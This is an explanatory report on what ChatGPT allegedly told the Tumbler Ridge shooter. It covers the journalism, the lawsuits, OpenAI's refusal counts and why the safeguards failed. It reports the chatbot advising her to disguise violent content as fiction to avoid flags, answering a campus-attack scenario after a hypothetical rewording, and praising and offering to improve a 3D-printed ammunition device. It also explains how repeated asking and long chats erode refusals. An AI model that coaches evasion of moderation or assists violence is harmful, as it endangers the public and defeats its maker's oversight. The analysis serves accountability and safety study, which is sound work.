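# What ChatGPT told the Tumbler Ridge shooter: The Tyee's report, the evidence and the dispute over responsibility

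## What happened at Tumbler Ridge, and what did The Tyee publish?

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in north-eastern British Columbia, Canada. She had written about gun violence to ChatGPT in 2025, and in June of that year the chatbot's American maker, OpenAI, banned her account without telling the police. The public first learned what ChatGPT had replied on 24 September 2026, when the American magazine Mother Jones quoted the conversations. On 3 November The Tyee, a reader-funded news site in British Columbia, ran *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026) by Mark Follman, who had also written the Mother Jones article. Survivors, bereaved families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California, where both sides are now arguing over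 the same conversations.

### The attack

Van Rootselaar shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home, then drove about 1.5 kilometres to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. She had once been a pupil there and had dropped out of school at 14. At the school she killed a 39-year-old educational assistant and five pupils: three girls aged 12 and two boys aged 12 and 13. David Eby, then the province's premier, said police arrived within two minutes of the first reports. She fired on them, retreated into an empty room and shot herself.

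Twenty-seven other people needed treatment, including two pupils with gunshot wounds. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) also gives the figure of 27, while Michigan Public (2026) put the injured at around two dozen. Some reports count nine dead because they include the shooter. One of the two wounded pupils, Maya Gebala, was 12 and has a permanent brain injury; a complaint on her behalf was among the first against OpenAI. The attack was Canada's deadliest school shooting since the 1989 massacre at the École Polytechnique in Montreal.

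The day after the February shooting, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who are investigating it, said they believed Van Rootselaar had acted alone. But on 6 October American prosecutors announced a charge of conspiracy to murder in a foreign country against James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington. They allege that he encouraged Van Rootselaar, gave her advice and money, and agreed to broadcast the attack. They also say that he tried at one point to talk her out of it.

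The origin of the guns has also become less clear. Police had once confiscated guns from the family home and later returned them, and in April Follman repeated in Mother Jones the authorities' assurance that these were not the guns used in the attack. But the Winnipeg Free Press (2026), in *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns*, reports that Bryant told officers she stole guns and ammunition from the family's safe and hid them in her room, and that the FBI's complaint against her links one of the guns to the earlier police seizure. The newspaper says only that these guns "may have been used" in the attack.

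### What the public knew before September

The Wall Street Journal first reported on the shooter's ChatGPT account ten days after the shooting. According to the Lethbridge Herald's (2026) summary of that report, OpenAI's automated review, which scans conversations for breaches of the usage rules, had flagged her scenarios of gun violence in June 2025. Employees had considered alerting the authorities, but the company had not done so. The RCMP confirmed one part of this the same day, that OpenAI had contacted investigators after the attack.

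OpenAI then confirmed the ban. Its leaders had decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold for referring a user to the police. At that time, the threshold required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

On 26 February, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, said that Van Rootselaar had evaded the company's June 2025 ban by using a second account. OpenAI found that account only after the RCMP announced her name, O'Leary said. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported the statement. OpenAI did not publish the text from either account.

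Two months later, in April, Follman wrote in Mother Jones that none of the June 2025 chat logs (what the shooter typed and what ChatGPT answered) had become public, and that it was still unclear how she had used the second account. When families filed the first seven lawsuits at the end of that month, they had no published conversations to cite. The complaint for Maya Gebala described the June 2025 flag, and Michigan Public reported that the suits alleged the model GPT-4o had played a crucial role.

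Survivors filed thirty more suits at the start of September. The New York Times (2026) summarized their central claim as being that OpenAI should have gone to the police when it shut the first account, eight months before the attack. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the same month. So for seven months the public argued mostly about whether OpenAI should have contacted the police, and almost nobody could argue about the replies ChatGPT had given.

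### From Mother Jones to The Tyee

Mother Jones published Follman's article on Thursday 24 September. The CTV reporter John Vennavally-Rao, whose interview with Follman appeared the next day, called it the first public description of what was in the shooter's two ChatGPT accounts. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the article quotes ChatGPT discussing the mechanics of mass killing with the shooter and explaining, on the second account, how she could phrase requests so that they would not be flagged.

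Officials in Canada seem to have learned this from the magazine. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she was shocked, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). A Canadian Press explainer, paNOW's *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026), reports that the office of Evan Solomon, the federal minister for artificial intelligence, said he had not previously known of the specific conversations. It also reports that Eby said criminal charges should follow if the reporting is accurate. Solomon would not discuss the details of the chats while the RCMP investigation was open, and none of the three officials vouched for the quotations.

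The Tyee published its version forty days after the original. Its presentation points to a republication of the September article, perhaps with edits, rather than a new investigation. Follman has the only byline. The line under the headline quotes ChatGPT telling the user that she could "still be twisted" as long as she was clever about it, words the Canadian Press had already taken from Mother Jones in September. The main picture's file name begins with "MJ", presumably for Mother Jones. The page's address has "Helped" where the headline has "Advised", which suggests that someone at The Tyee changed the verb.

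It is harder to say how much else the editors changed. Bryant's arrest fell between the two dates, so an updated text could have included it. The Tyee could not have included Follman's next report, which Mother Jones published sixteen days later, on 19 November. That report is about an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer. According to Owen (2026), in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*, it quotes ChatGPT praising the device and later offering to help improve it. Brenna Owen, of the Canadian Press, presents the report as the sequel to the magazine's September article.

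The Tyee's article and the American investigation have the same author and probably draw on the same material, so they count as one piece of evidence. A Canadian reader who came across The Tyee's article in November could easily mistake it for a local investigation that had confirmed the American one.

### Follman's evidence

Follman, national affairs editor at Mother Jones, told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and had spoken with multiple sources who had knowledge of the matter. His claim to have seen the chats himself is a stronger basis than hearsay from people who had seen them, but "significant portions" is vague. It could mean most of two accounts or a few hundred messages out of many thousands, and someone else may have chosen which ones he saw.

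The article gives less information about its sources than the interview does. The Canadian Press noted in the Winnipeg Free Press on the day of publication that the article "does not describe its sources", and repeated the point two days later in an explainer in paNOW. Owen wrote that the November report quoted multiple unnamed sources.

His April article suggests why. For it, he interviewed five leaders in threat assessment, the practice of judging whether someone is moving towards violence and stepping in to prevent it, and two AI experts at large American technology companies who knew OpenAI's safety operations. Most spoke on condition of anonymity because of the police investigation and a victim's lawsuit. Those reasons would apply even more strongly to anyone who passed on a dead teenager's private conversations. The secrecy is understandable, but readers still can't judge the sources'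 motives.

Only a few parties could have held the logs. OpenAI had them, and the RCMP probably did too. When the Canadian Press asked whether the force had seen the conversations, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark did not directly confirm it, but said that investigators had used every legal process available to obtain digital records and that all the companies they approached had complied. By December the plaintiffs were also quoting from the chats. A plaintiff would have an obvious motive to pass on the most damaging pages, and an employee who had lost the internal argument of June 2025 might have one too. No public evidence links any of these people to Follman, and he may have obtained the material another way.

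He told Vennavally-Rao that he had sent OpenAI several rounds of detailed questions over a period of months and had asked for interviews, and that the company declined to answer anything about this reporting. He had asked, among other things, whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged the second account and, if so, what the company did. In the spring, OpenAI responded to his requests for Mother Jones by emailing a statement of sympathy that mentioned its cooperation with the RCMP, but it refused an interview with a safety leader and did not answer his specific written questions. The Canadian Press repeatedly asked OpenAI about the September article and got no reply.

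A company facing more than thirty lawsuits has good legal reasons to say nothing about a damaging story, whether it is right or wrong, so its silence is not strong evidence of either.

Follman's employer, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is the parent organisation of Mother Jones and has sued OpenAI for copyright violations. OpenAI denies the allegations. Follman disclosed the lawsuit in the April article. The copyright case does not depend on the Tumbler Ridge logs, but the publisher stands to gain, at least in a general way, when OpenAI looks careless.

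This conflict probably gives readers little reason to doubt that the quotations are authentic. OpenAI holds the complete record and could have exposed an invented line within hours, so fabrication would have been reckless. The conflict matters more for selection and emphasis, where no such check existed. In the spring, before he reported on the logs, Follman had also tested ChatGPT himself with loaded questions about firearms, received detailed and encouraging answers, and written that its guardrails were "hardly infallible". That experience should help him recognise failures in the logs, but it may also make him quicker to quote them than the long stretches in which the safeguards worked.

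### What later evidence confirms and contests

Much of the coverage after 24 September repeats quotations from Mother Jones and adds no evidence about the chats. Canadian newsrooms were open about this. In December, Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* still cited the magazine for the claim that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards. Corroboration has to come from people who had access to something other than Follman's article.

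The outline of the story comes from what OpenAI had admitted before his report. It said it had flagged and banned the shooter's account, and that it was late to discover a second one.

Some independent evidence supports Follman's account of what Van Rootselaar typed. He reports, according to paNOW's summary, that her first account was closed because she asked for help with scenarios of a massacre at a real and well-known shopping mall. In a January 2026 message to Bryant, quoted in the FBI's complaint against him, she raised the idea of attacking her old school instead of a mall. Administrators of the gaming platform Roblox also found that she had built a game there that simulated a mall shooting. The FBI's description of a 3D-printed part on one of her guns gives weaker support to the November report, though Follman describes a different part. This evidence fits his account of her preoccupations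 but does not establish what ChatGPT wrote in reply.

The best evidence so far about the replies comes from the California litigation. On 3 December US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed (Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, CP24, 2026). One of her reasons bears directly on Follman. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that she wrote that blanket sealing was particularly inappropriate because media coverage had already made many of the communications public. She could hardly reason that way if she thought the press had printed things that were not in the record. But she was ruling on secrecy and did not go through the published quotations one by one.

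Under her order, tactical advice and practical guidance on making weapons or explosives will stay sealed at the plaintiffs' own request, along with some identifying details. The request suggests that the plaintiffs had reason to think such material was there. This is consistent with Follman's statement to CTV that the accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, but the redactions do not show whether the user or the model wrote the dangerous passages.

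OpenAI gave its fullest answer on 7 December, when it asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says the company accused the plaintiffs of quoting and characterising the chats selectively. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT turned the shooter down over 1,800 times and suggested professional help on more than 500 occasions. The company also disputed the claim that updates in autumn 2025 had made violent content easier for her to obtain, citing a message in which she complained about the newer versions.

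OpenAI directed this objection at the plaintiffs' lawyers, but it would also apply to a magazine article made of excerpts. In the arguments that Bot Mutiny relays, OpenAI objects to how the excerpts were selected and interpreted, and it uses the logs in its own defence. Those arguments do not amount to a claim that the published replies are false.

The numbers also don't show whether Follman's selection is misleading. He had already told Vennavally-Rao that ChatGPT sometimes pushed back or refused, and that the shooter got past the refusals by repeating her prompts or altering them slightly. A user who asks again after every refusal will get many refusals, so the figure of 1,800 is equally compatible with OpenAI's account that the system held firm and Follman's account that she wore it down. Readers would need the total number of prompts, and the share of refusals she got past on a later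 attempt, to decide between the two.

Corley set 8 December for the release of the logs. Anyone will then be able to compare Follman's quotations with the messages around them and see how typical they were. But the passages that will stay sealed include the tactical advice, the subject of Follman's gravest claims, and for those passages the public will still depend on him and the lawyers who have read them. Follman also asks whether OpenAI's systems flagged the second account. Any answer would be in the company's internal records, not in the conversations.

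## What did ChatGPT say to the shooter?

Nearly everything the public knows about what ChatGPT told the shooter comes from Follman's two articles for Mother Jones. Mark Stacey, whose wife Shannda Aviugana-Durand was the educational assistant who died at the school, has since described some of the chatbot's stories in an amended complaint against OpenAI. OpenAI has also since told the plaintiffs how many times ChatGPT refused the shooter and how many times it recommended professional help.

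People arguing about the case often fail to distinguish four kinds of reply: refusals, information about facts or how something works, encouragement that praises the user or joins in with what she is imagining, and advice on keeping OpenAI's systems from noticing her. One message can combine several of these. OpenAI's totals cover refusals and recommendations of help, while Follman and the plaintiffs mostly cite the other kinds of reply, so both sides could be describing the same logs accurately.

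### The first account, up to June 2025

OpenAI has said little about what the first account contained. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* quotes the company's explanation that someone had misused the account in "furtherance of violent activities". Follman's April 2026 article in Mother Jones adds that automated review had flagged "extensive activity", which suggests a series of messages rather than a single prompt.

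The link between the ban and her request about a real shopping mall comes from Follman's reporting, which paNOW summarises. OpenAI has confirmed only the ban and the general subject.

Neither the request nor the ban shows whether ChatGPT refused her every time in the months before the ban or wrote what she wanted. Automated review scans whole conversations, so a request could trigger it even if ChatGPT had declined.

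One of the stories described in Stacey's complaint is about a mass shooting in a mall. The press report of the complaint dates the stories only to "the months before" the attack, so ChatGPT could have written this one before or after June 2025. If it was before, ChatGPT produced the kind of material for which OpenAI then banned her; otherwise, she returned to the subject on a new account and ChatGPT wrote what she asked for.

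### Advice on avoiding another ban

At some point after the ban, Van Rootselaar began using the second account and told ChatGPT what had happened to the first. According to Follman's findings, as relayed by Vennavally-Rao, the chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged the earlier material, then advised her to present violent content as fictional so that it would "never get flagged again". The advice included the line "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it", which The Tyee later placed under the headline of Follman's article.

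The explanation was probably a guess. ChatGPT would not normally be able to look up OpenAI's enforcement records, and it had her own description of the ban to work from. The advice that followed is more serious, and Follman called that part of the September article "quite astonishing".

ChatGPT's reply can be read charitably. People write thrillers and horror stories with ChatGPT, and a novelist who lost an account over a violent chapter might reasonably ask how to avoid losing the next one. An honest answer would include making clear that the chapter is fiction. If Van Rootselaar presented herself as a writer in the logged conversations, the reply looks more like a poor answer to a plausible question.

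Follman's quotations count against that reading. The stated purpose of the advice was to escape flags, which is different from following the rules. "You can still be twisted" implies that the user can keep the content if she changes how she presents it. Hearing this would show someone who wasn't writing a novel how to look like someone who was, though it would do a real novelist no harm. The sentence also encourages the user, because it treats the wish to be twisted as something to accommodate.

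ChatGPT can refuse a request on the spot, and automated review can flag the conversation for OpenAI's staff afterwards. The quoted advice is about flags, but Follman told Vennavally-Rao that Van Rootselaar got past refusals with the same sort of rewording.

It is less certain whether the advice also kept the second account away from human reviewers. OpenAI says it identified that account only after the RCMP had named the shooter, and RED FM's *The Tumbler Ridge shooter had another Chat GPT account* (2026) reports that the company then passed the account to the police. That timing is consistent with the advice having worked, but also with the software having flagged the account and nobody having followed it up.

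### A scenario that ChatGPT first declined

In Follman's clearest example of ChatGPT reversing a refusal, Van Rootselaar asked for a scenario about an armed attack on a college campus, and ChatGPT declined. Van Rootselaar sent the request again as a hypothetical, and it complied. According to Follman, the answer described how well a type of gun would work in crowded indoor spaces and estimated how many people an attacker might hit.

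This exchange is more damaging than a bad answer on its own would be. Had ChatGPT simply answered the first time, OpenAI could say that the model had misjudged an ambiguous request. The first reply shows that the model had already treated the subject as off limits, and between the two attempts she had changed only the presentation. (Why so small a change should matter is a question about how the safeguards work, and the next section takes it up.)

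The answer was mainly information, but its tone was closer to encouragement. The Canadian Press, in the Winnipeg Free Press, said that ChatGPT "vividly describes" the gun's effect, and the quoted sentences read more like an enthusiast's review than a warning.

People can reasonably disagree about how specific the information was. The headline of *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) calls it extremely specific advice on maximising casualties. The widely reprinted sentences do not support a description that strong. They contain descriptions and estimates, with several stated uncertainties, but no plan. However, these sentences may well be milder than the rest, because newspapers have good reason not to reprint the most specific passages and the court has allowed the parties to black out operational guidance in their filings.

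It is also a single example. Follman said in general terms that she got past refusals by repeating or adjusting her prompts, which implies that it happened more than once, but he did not tell CTV how many times.

### The 3D-printed device, September 2025

Follman's November article describes exchanges about physical objects, presumably from the second account, since OpenAI had closed the first in June. Owen reports that in September 2025 Van Rootselaar uploaded a photograph of an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and marked with the name "Jess". ChatGPT replied, "That's super cute," and complimented the quality of the print.

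Later she had trouble with a part inside the device, and Follman says ChatGPT helped her solve the problem. In the passage Owen quotes, ChatGPT offered to work out the specification for a better part if she first gave it some details.

ChatGPT encouraged her with the compliment and gave her information with the repair advice. Neither reply, as quoted, depends on a fictional or hypothetical framing. She showed ChatGPT a real object and described a real fault, and its wording shows that it recognised what the object was for. The defence that a chatbot must be free to write dark fiction therefore doesn't apply to this exchange.

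OpenAI could offer a different excuse, that ChatGPT responded to her as it would to a hobbyist. Many lawful gun owners like to make and mend accessories, and ChatGPT tends to give compliments like the one on the lettering to anyone who uploads a photograph of their handiwork. The exchange alone might not have alarmed a human reader much either. It is alarming because the same user had reported a ban for violent content in earlier conversations. The hobbyist excuse is much weaker if ChatGPT could draw on those conversations when it answered, which is not publicly known.

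The quoted offer is conditional, and Owen's report does not say whether Van Rootselaar supplied the details or what ChatGPT then calculated. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes the alleged advice more broadly, as covering how to assemble and use more than one 3D-printed accessory.

Some retellings have gone further than the evidence. The newsletter Armed with Reason (2026), in *GVPanorama*, said that ChatGPT's advice "helped her build the guns". Owen and Joveski, however, both write about accessories, and Bryant told investigators that the guns came from the family's safe.

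### Explosives, self-harm and fame

The same newsletter quotes a sentence from the November article about the shooter's conversations around the time of the 3D-printing exchanges. By Follman's account, they also covered explosives, suicide and what he called "graphic narrative fantasies about mass shootings".

He had told CTV much the same in September. He said the two accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and talk of becoming notorious in the media and online. He said she had also uploaded graphic images, some of deadly violence against others and some of self-harm.

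If Follman is right, these descriptions show which subjects the shooter raised with ChatGPT, but they reveal much less about how it responded. The discussion of explosives might have consisted only of refusals, or it might have included a usable answer. When she raised suicide, ChatGPT may have given her a helpline number, and some of the recommendations of help that OpenAI has counted probably came from those exchanges. Follman did not say in his remarks to CTV whether the chatbot discouraged the idea of fame, ignored it or played along. The fact that these subjects appear in the same sentence as others ChatGPT did advise her on does not show that it advised her on these too.

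### Stories in which she was the killer

On 8 December, The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026) reported on Stacey's amended complaint. According to the complaint, Van Rootselaar repeatedly prompted ChatGPT to write violent stories, and it gave her a series in which she committed gun violence. In one she shot a child, and in another she carried out a mass shooting in a mall.

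This allegation comes from a plaintiff whose lawyers want to horrify a jury, but it is still some evidence of what the logs contain, because American federal courts can penalise lawyers who assert facts without support. A whole story is also less likely than a single sentence to mislead when taken out of context. The messages around each story could still matter, since they might show that ChatGPT had first refused several times, or had stopped to ask whether she was all right.

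The complaint fits Follman's "graphic narrative fantasies" and adds the important fact that the shooter was their main character. Violent fiction about invented people is ordinary, and a chatbot that refused to write it would be useless to many novelists. A user who repeatedly asks for stories in which she murders people is making a different kind of request, and a careful human collaborator would eventually stop and ask why. Whether ChatGPT could have recognized the difference depends partly on how she phrased her requests. They would have shown that the character was her if she used her own name or wrote in the first person, but may not have if she used an online alias.

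The stories do not fit neatly into any of the four kinds of reply. They probably taught her very little. They are closest to encouragement, because each one depicted her carrying out a killing. But fiction can also dwell on grief and consequences, so judging the stories depends a good deal on their tone. In its advice on avoiding bans, by Follman's account, ChatGPT had told her that fiction was the way to keep violent content from attracting attention, and at least some of what she then asked for was fiction. Dates for the individual stories would show whether she was following that advice, but the press report does not give them.

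### The day of the attack

Van Rootselaar's last exchanges with ChatGPT were on 10 February 2026, the day of the shooting. Vennavally-Rao, citing Follman, says they were about what time of the school day shootings happen and the timing of well-known past attacks.

If ChatGPT answered, it gave her the kind of information that newspapers and researchers publish. A student writing an essay on school safety could ask the same thing. The danger came from who was asking, the day she asked, and what her account already contained. A safeguard that checked the account's history would have had many reasons to stop the exchange, but it would have had little reason to do so based on the question alone. Follman's description, as CTV relayed it, doesn't include the hour of the exchange or the text of the reply, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT responded to that history in any way.

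### What OpenAI's counts can show

In its motion of 7 December, OpenAI complained about selective quotation and, according to Bot Mutiny, said that ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

If OpenAI has counted honestly, ChatGPT often refused her, and several hundred times it gave the reply a cautious designer would want for someone in distress. The quotations alone might give the false impression that it went along with everything.

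The 1,800 refusals are hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts she sent. If she sent 2,000, ChatGPT refused nine in ten, but if she sent 20,000, it refused fewer than one in ten. Most of the prompts it didn't refuse might have been about homework or small talk. The useful total would be the number of prompts ChatGPT should have refused, but to count those, someone has to read the logs and make judgements that the other side will dispute.

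The number of refusals also doesn't show how often ChatGPT refused a forbidden request and then answered it when she asked again. If it refused five times on average before answering, 1,800 refusals would mean 360 answers, whereas if it never answered, there would be none. Follman's campus example shows that it happened at least once, but neither he nor OpenAI has said how many times.

OpenAI would also have to explain what it counted. It may or may not have counted safe completions, in which the model helps only as far as it judges safe, as refusals. If it did, some of the 1,800 "refusals" contained partial answers. ChatGPT may also have refused some prompts for reasons unrelated to violence. A single reply could decline a request and recommend a counsellor, so adding the two totals could count some replies twice. A recommendation of help also does not mean that ChatGPT withheld the rest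 of the answer, since it can suggest a crisis line in one paragraph and continue the story in the next.

The largest gap is that neither total covers the content of the answers she did receive. Even a thousand refusals don't protect against one usable answer about a weapon. The advice on avoiding flags makes this worse. If Follman is right that she used it to get past later refusals, that single reply made many of the refusals OpenAI is now counting less effective.

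Even spread over a full year, 1,800 refusals come to about five a day. Unless a large share of them concerned harmless subjects, the shooter kept asking for forbidden material almost daily, and each refusal left a record of it.

OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' claim about the autumn 2025 updates. It says the shooter complained about the newer versions after a string of safe completions and added that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent, according to the company.

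This is better evidence than the raw totals because it records how a determined user reacted to the change, and users don't usually complain when a product becomes more compliant. But if she left because the newer versions gave her less of what she wanted, the older versions had presumably given her more. That would support OpenAI's account of the autumn but weaken its account of the summer.

She may have stayed interested in the subject even as her use of ChatGPT fell. She said she would go elsewhere, so another company may hold her later conversations. A tenth of very heavy use could still be a lot of messages, and by Follman's account she was asking ChatGPT about school shootings on the day of the attack.

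Both sides can now check the figures. British Columbia's attorney general was still complaining in September that OpenAI would not give the province the chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). By December the province had the complete logs and had attached them to its complaint as an exhibit.

On 3 December, Judge Corley ordered the amended complaints and the plaintiffs' briefs to be placed on the public docket on 8 December, with redactions. Some headlines described this as releasing the logs, but Bot Mutiny reads the order as keeping the exhibit with the full conversations out of public view for now. Corley gave the parties seven days to confer about the exhibit and fourteen days to file a motion on what should stay sealed. Until she rules, the public can read only the passages the plaintiffs chose and the totals OpenAI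 chose, so outsiders cannot count what came after each refusal.

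## Why did ChatGPT's safeguards fail?

According to Follman, ChatGPT refused to write a scenario about an attack on a campus, then wrote it when Van Rootselaar called it hypothetical. ChatGPT's refusals come mostly from training on graded examples of good and bad answers, which can make it very likely to refuse a request without guaranteeing that it will. A program that compared each request with a list of forbidden subjects would have treated both versions of the request the same way.

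### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Before any safety training, a language model has only learned to continue text, and it will continue instructions for a weapon as readily as a recipe. OpenAI then has people and other models grade its answers to sample requests, and further training makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. For years, this training mostly taught the model to infer the user's intent from the wording of a dangerous request, then either answer in full or decline.

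In August 2025, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah, Brakman and colleagues argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that a yes-or-no choice about whether to answer works badly for requests that could come from an innocent person or a dangerous one. If the model treats the user as harmless, it answers in full, including the part that only an attacker needs.

Their alternative, the safe completion, bases the judgement on the content of the answer rather than the user's purpose. In training, each answer is scored for helpfulness and for following the safety rules, and the model's reward is the two scores multiplied together. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A very helpful answer (0.9) that breaks the rules (0) gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal might be safe (1) but unhelpful (0.1), for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general idea but leaves out the dangerous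 specifics might get 0.6. The researchers found that models trained this way were safer on ambiguous requests than models trained to refuse, and that their remaining mistakes were less serious.

OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate programs that read what users type and what the model writes. They can block a reply or pass a conversation to the company's staff. In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was and let through content they should have blocked. The GPT-5 system card describes a more elaborate system for biological weapons, in which a fast program picks out conversations on the subject and a slower model then examines the answers. OpenAI can be heavy-handed there because few people need detailed help with pathogens, but guns are a much more ordinary subject.

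ChatGPT's safeguards enforce OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. It permits violent material in creative work, but the model should withhold help it would normally give once a user has made a harmful purpose clear. A model that applied those rules well could still have written Van Rootselaar a thriller, but it should have been much more careful with someone who had already lost an account over violent content and was asking how to keep the next one.

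### Which models she used

OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT several times while Van Rootselaar was using it. In the first lawsuits, the families' lawyers blamed GPT-4o, which they had probably identified from the dates.

The dates support their claim about the first account. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, two months after the ban. It is less clear whether Van Rootselaar used GPT-4o on the second account. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers and kept it available until 13 February 2026, three days after the attack. She could have gone back to it if she was paying, but there is no public evidence about whether she was.

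According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's defence is that the replies before the shooter's complaint about the newer versions were safe completions. OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5, so a model from the GPT-5 family probably produced them.

The conversation about the 3D-printed device also took place after the switch, in September 2025. If she was using the default model, a model with the improved training complimented her on the device and offered to help her improve it. In that case, the plaintiffs could not blame the whole failure on GPT-4o, and OpenAI could not say it had already fixed the problem. ChatGPT's stored conversations normally record which model wrote each reply, so the lawyers who hold the complete logs may already know which one she was using.

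### Why fiction and hypotheticals get through

A model's training text includes many crime novels, film scripts and academic papers about violence, and the Model Spec allows the model to write such things. A request framed as fiction or research therefore resembles many that the model should answer. Calling something a story or a hypothetical changes the model's estimate of what the user wants, even when the information requested is the same.

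Vennavally-Rao reports that the two campus prompts differed by a single word. One word could plausibly be enough to change the response of a model trained to refuse, because it bases its decision on apparent intent. The word should matter much less to a model trained on safe completions, because an estimate of how many people an attacker might hit is equally useful to an attacker with either wording. So either a model with the older refusal training wrote the answer, or a newer one failed at what its designers had set out to improve. CTV doesn't give a date for the exchange that would show which happened.

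The stories described in Mark Stacey's complaint expose a different weakness, which safe completions don't obviously help with. That method is good at catching dangerous information, but a story about a mall shooting may contain none. The warning sign was the whole series of requests, which a method that scores one answer at a time can easily miss.

ChatGPT's advice about avoiding another ban probably got through because it didn't look dangerous. The sentences that Follman quotes mention no weapon, target or threat, so a classifier that looks for violence would find little to flag. A user who asks why she lost an account and how to keep the next one also sounds like an ordinary customer with a complaint. OpenAI may have given the model thousands of examples of how to handle questions about weapons and very few of how to handle questions about OpenAI's own enforcement. That is a guess, but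 it would explain why a model that often refused violent requests readily described how to disguise them.

### The same question from different people

ChatGPT cannot verify who is typing. It bases its responses on the current conversation and whatever the product has stored about the user, and it cannot check whether any of that information is true.

Mother Jones, citing chat logs obtained by the Tallahassee station WCTV, reported that the man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT a basic question about operating his gun three minutes before the shooting began. ChatGPT answered and offered to adapt the answer if his gun was a different model. Any new gun owner might ask the same question, but his earlier conversations had included suicidal thoughts, questions about what happens to school shooters in court, and a question about when the student union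 would be busiest.

Van Rootselaar's questions on the day of her own attack were just as ordinary, but ChatGPT could in principle have interpreted them in light of her history. In April 2025, OpenAI gave paying users a feature that drew on past conversations, and in June it extended a lighter version to free users. Users can switch the feature off, and it is not publicly known whether she did. OpenAI built it mainly to save people from repeating details such as their jobs or allergies. Even if ChatGPT had stored the fact that a user had been banned for violent content, it would not necessarily have treated her next question about guns with suspicion. Her second account also began with no stored history, because none carries over after a ban.

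### Asking again, and long conversations

Follman says that repeating prompts helped Van Rootselaar get past some refusals. This can work because a language model draws each reply from a range of probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A high refusal rate in testing can therefore be poor protection against someone who keeps asking. If a model refuses a request 95 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who asks 45 times has about a nine in ten chance.

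Attempts within one conversation are not really independent, because the model reads the earlier messages before it replies. An earlier refusal may make another more likely, but a long conversation can also make a refusal less likely. In the August 2025 post, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. It gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that went against its safeguards.

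The failure has several likely causes. Developers have tended to train and test models on short exchanges, so models are less prepared for a conversation of several hundred messages. The model also bases its replies on the preceding text, and after fifty pages of a violent story, the most natural continuation is more violence.

It is unclear whether this happened in Van Rootselaar's conversations. Follman spoke of long fantasies about mass killing, which would fit, but nobody has published the length of any conversation or shown that refusals became rarer towards the end of one. If requests succeeded early in new conversations, that would suggest their wording or luck was the reason.

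### The habit of agreeing

Models also learn to please users, a habit researchers call sycophancy. If people rate warm, approving answers above cool ones, training makes later answers warmer. In late April 2025, weeks before it banned the first account, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company said it had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the training that kept flattery in check.

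OpenAI removed the worst of ChatGPT's sycophancy, but milder forms remained, and calling the 3D-printed device "super cute" is a small, clear example. A sycophantic model tends to start with a compliment, and there may be no later check on whether the object was appropriate to praise.

A threat-assessment specialist with psychiatric expertise told Mother Jones that chatbots collect details from what a person types and reflect those thoughts back, and that they can be "really good at the care and feeding of a delusion." He had seen this effect in about half a dozen recent cases. He spoke anonymously and about other cases, so his account supports the general mechanism more than anything specific about Tumbler Ridge.

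ChatGPT's offers of further help to the man in Florida and, by Follman's account, to Van Rootselaar are part of the same habit. Such closing offers are useful when someone is working on a spreadsheet, but in these conversations they invited users to move from a general question to one about their own weapon.

### The dispute over the autumn 2025 updates

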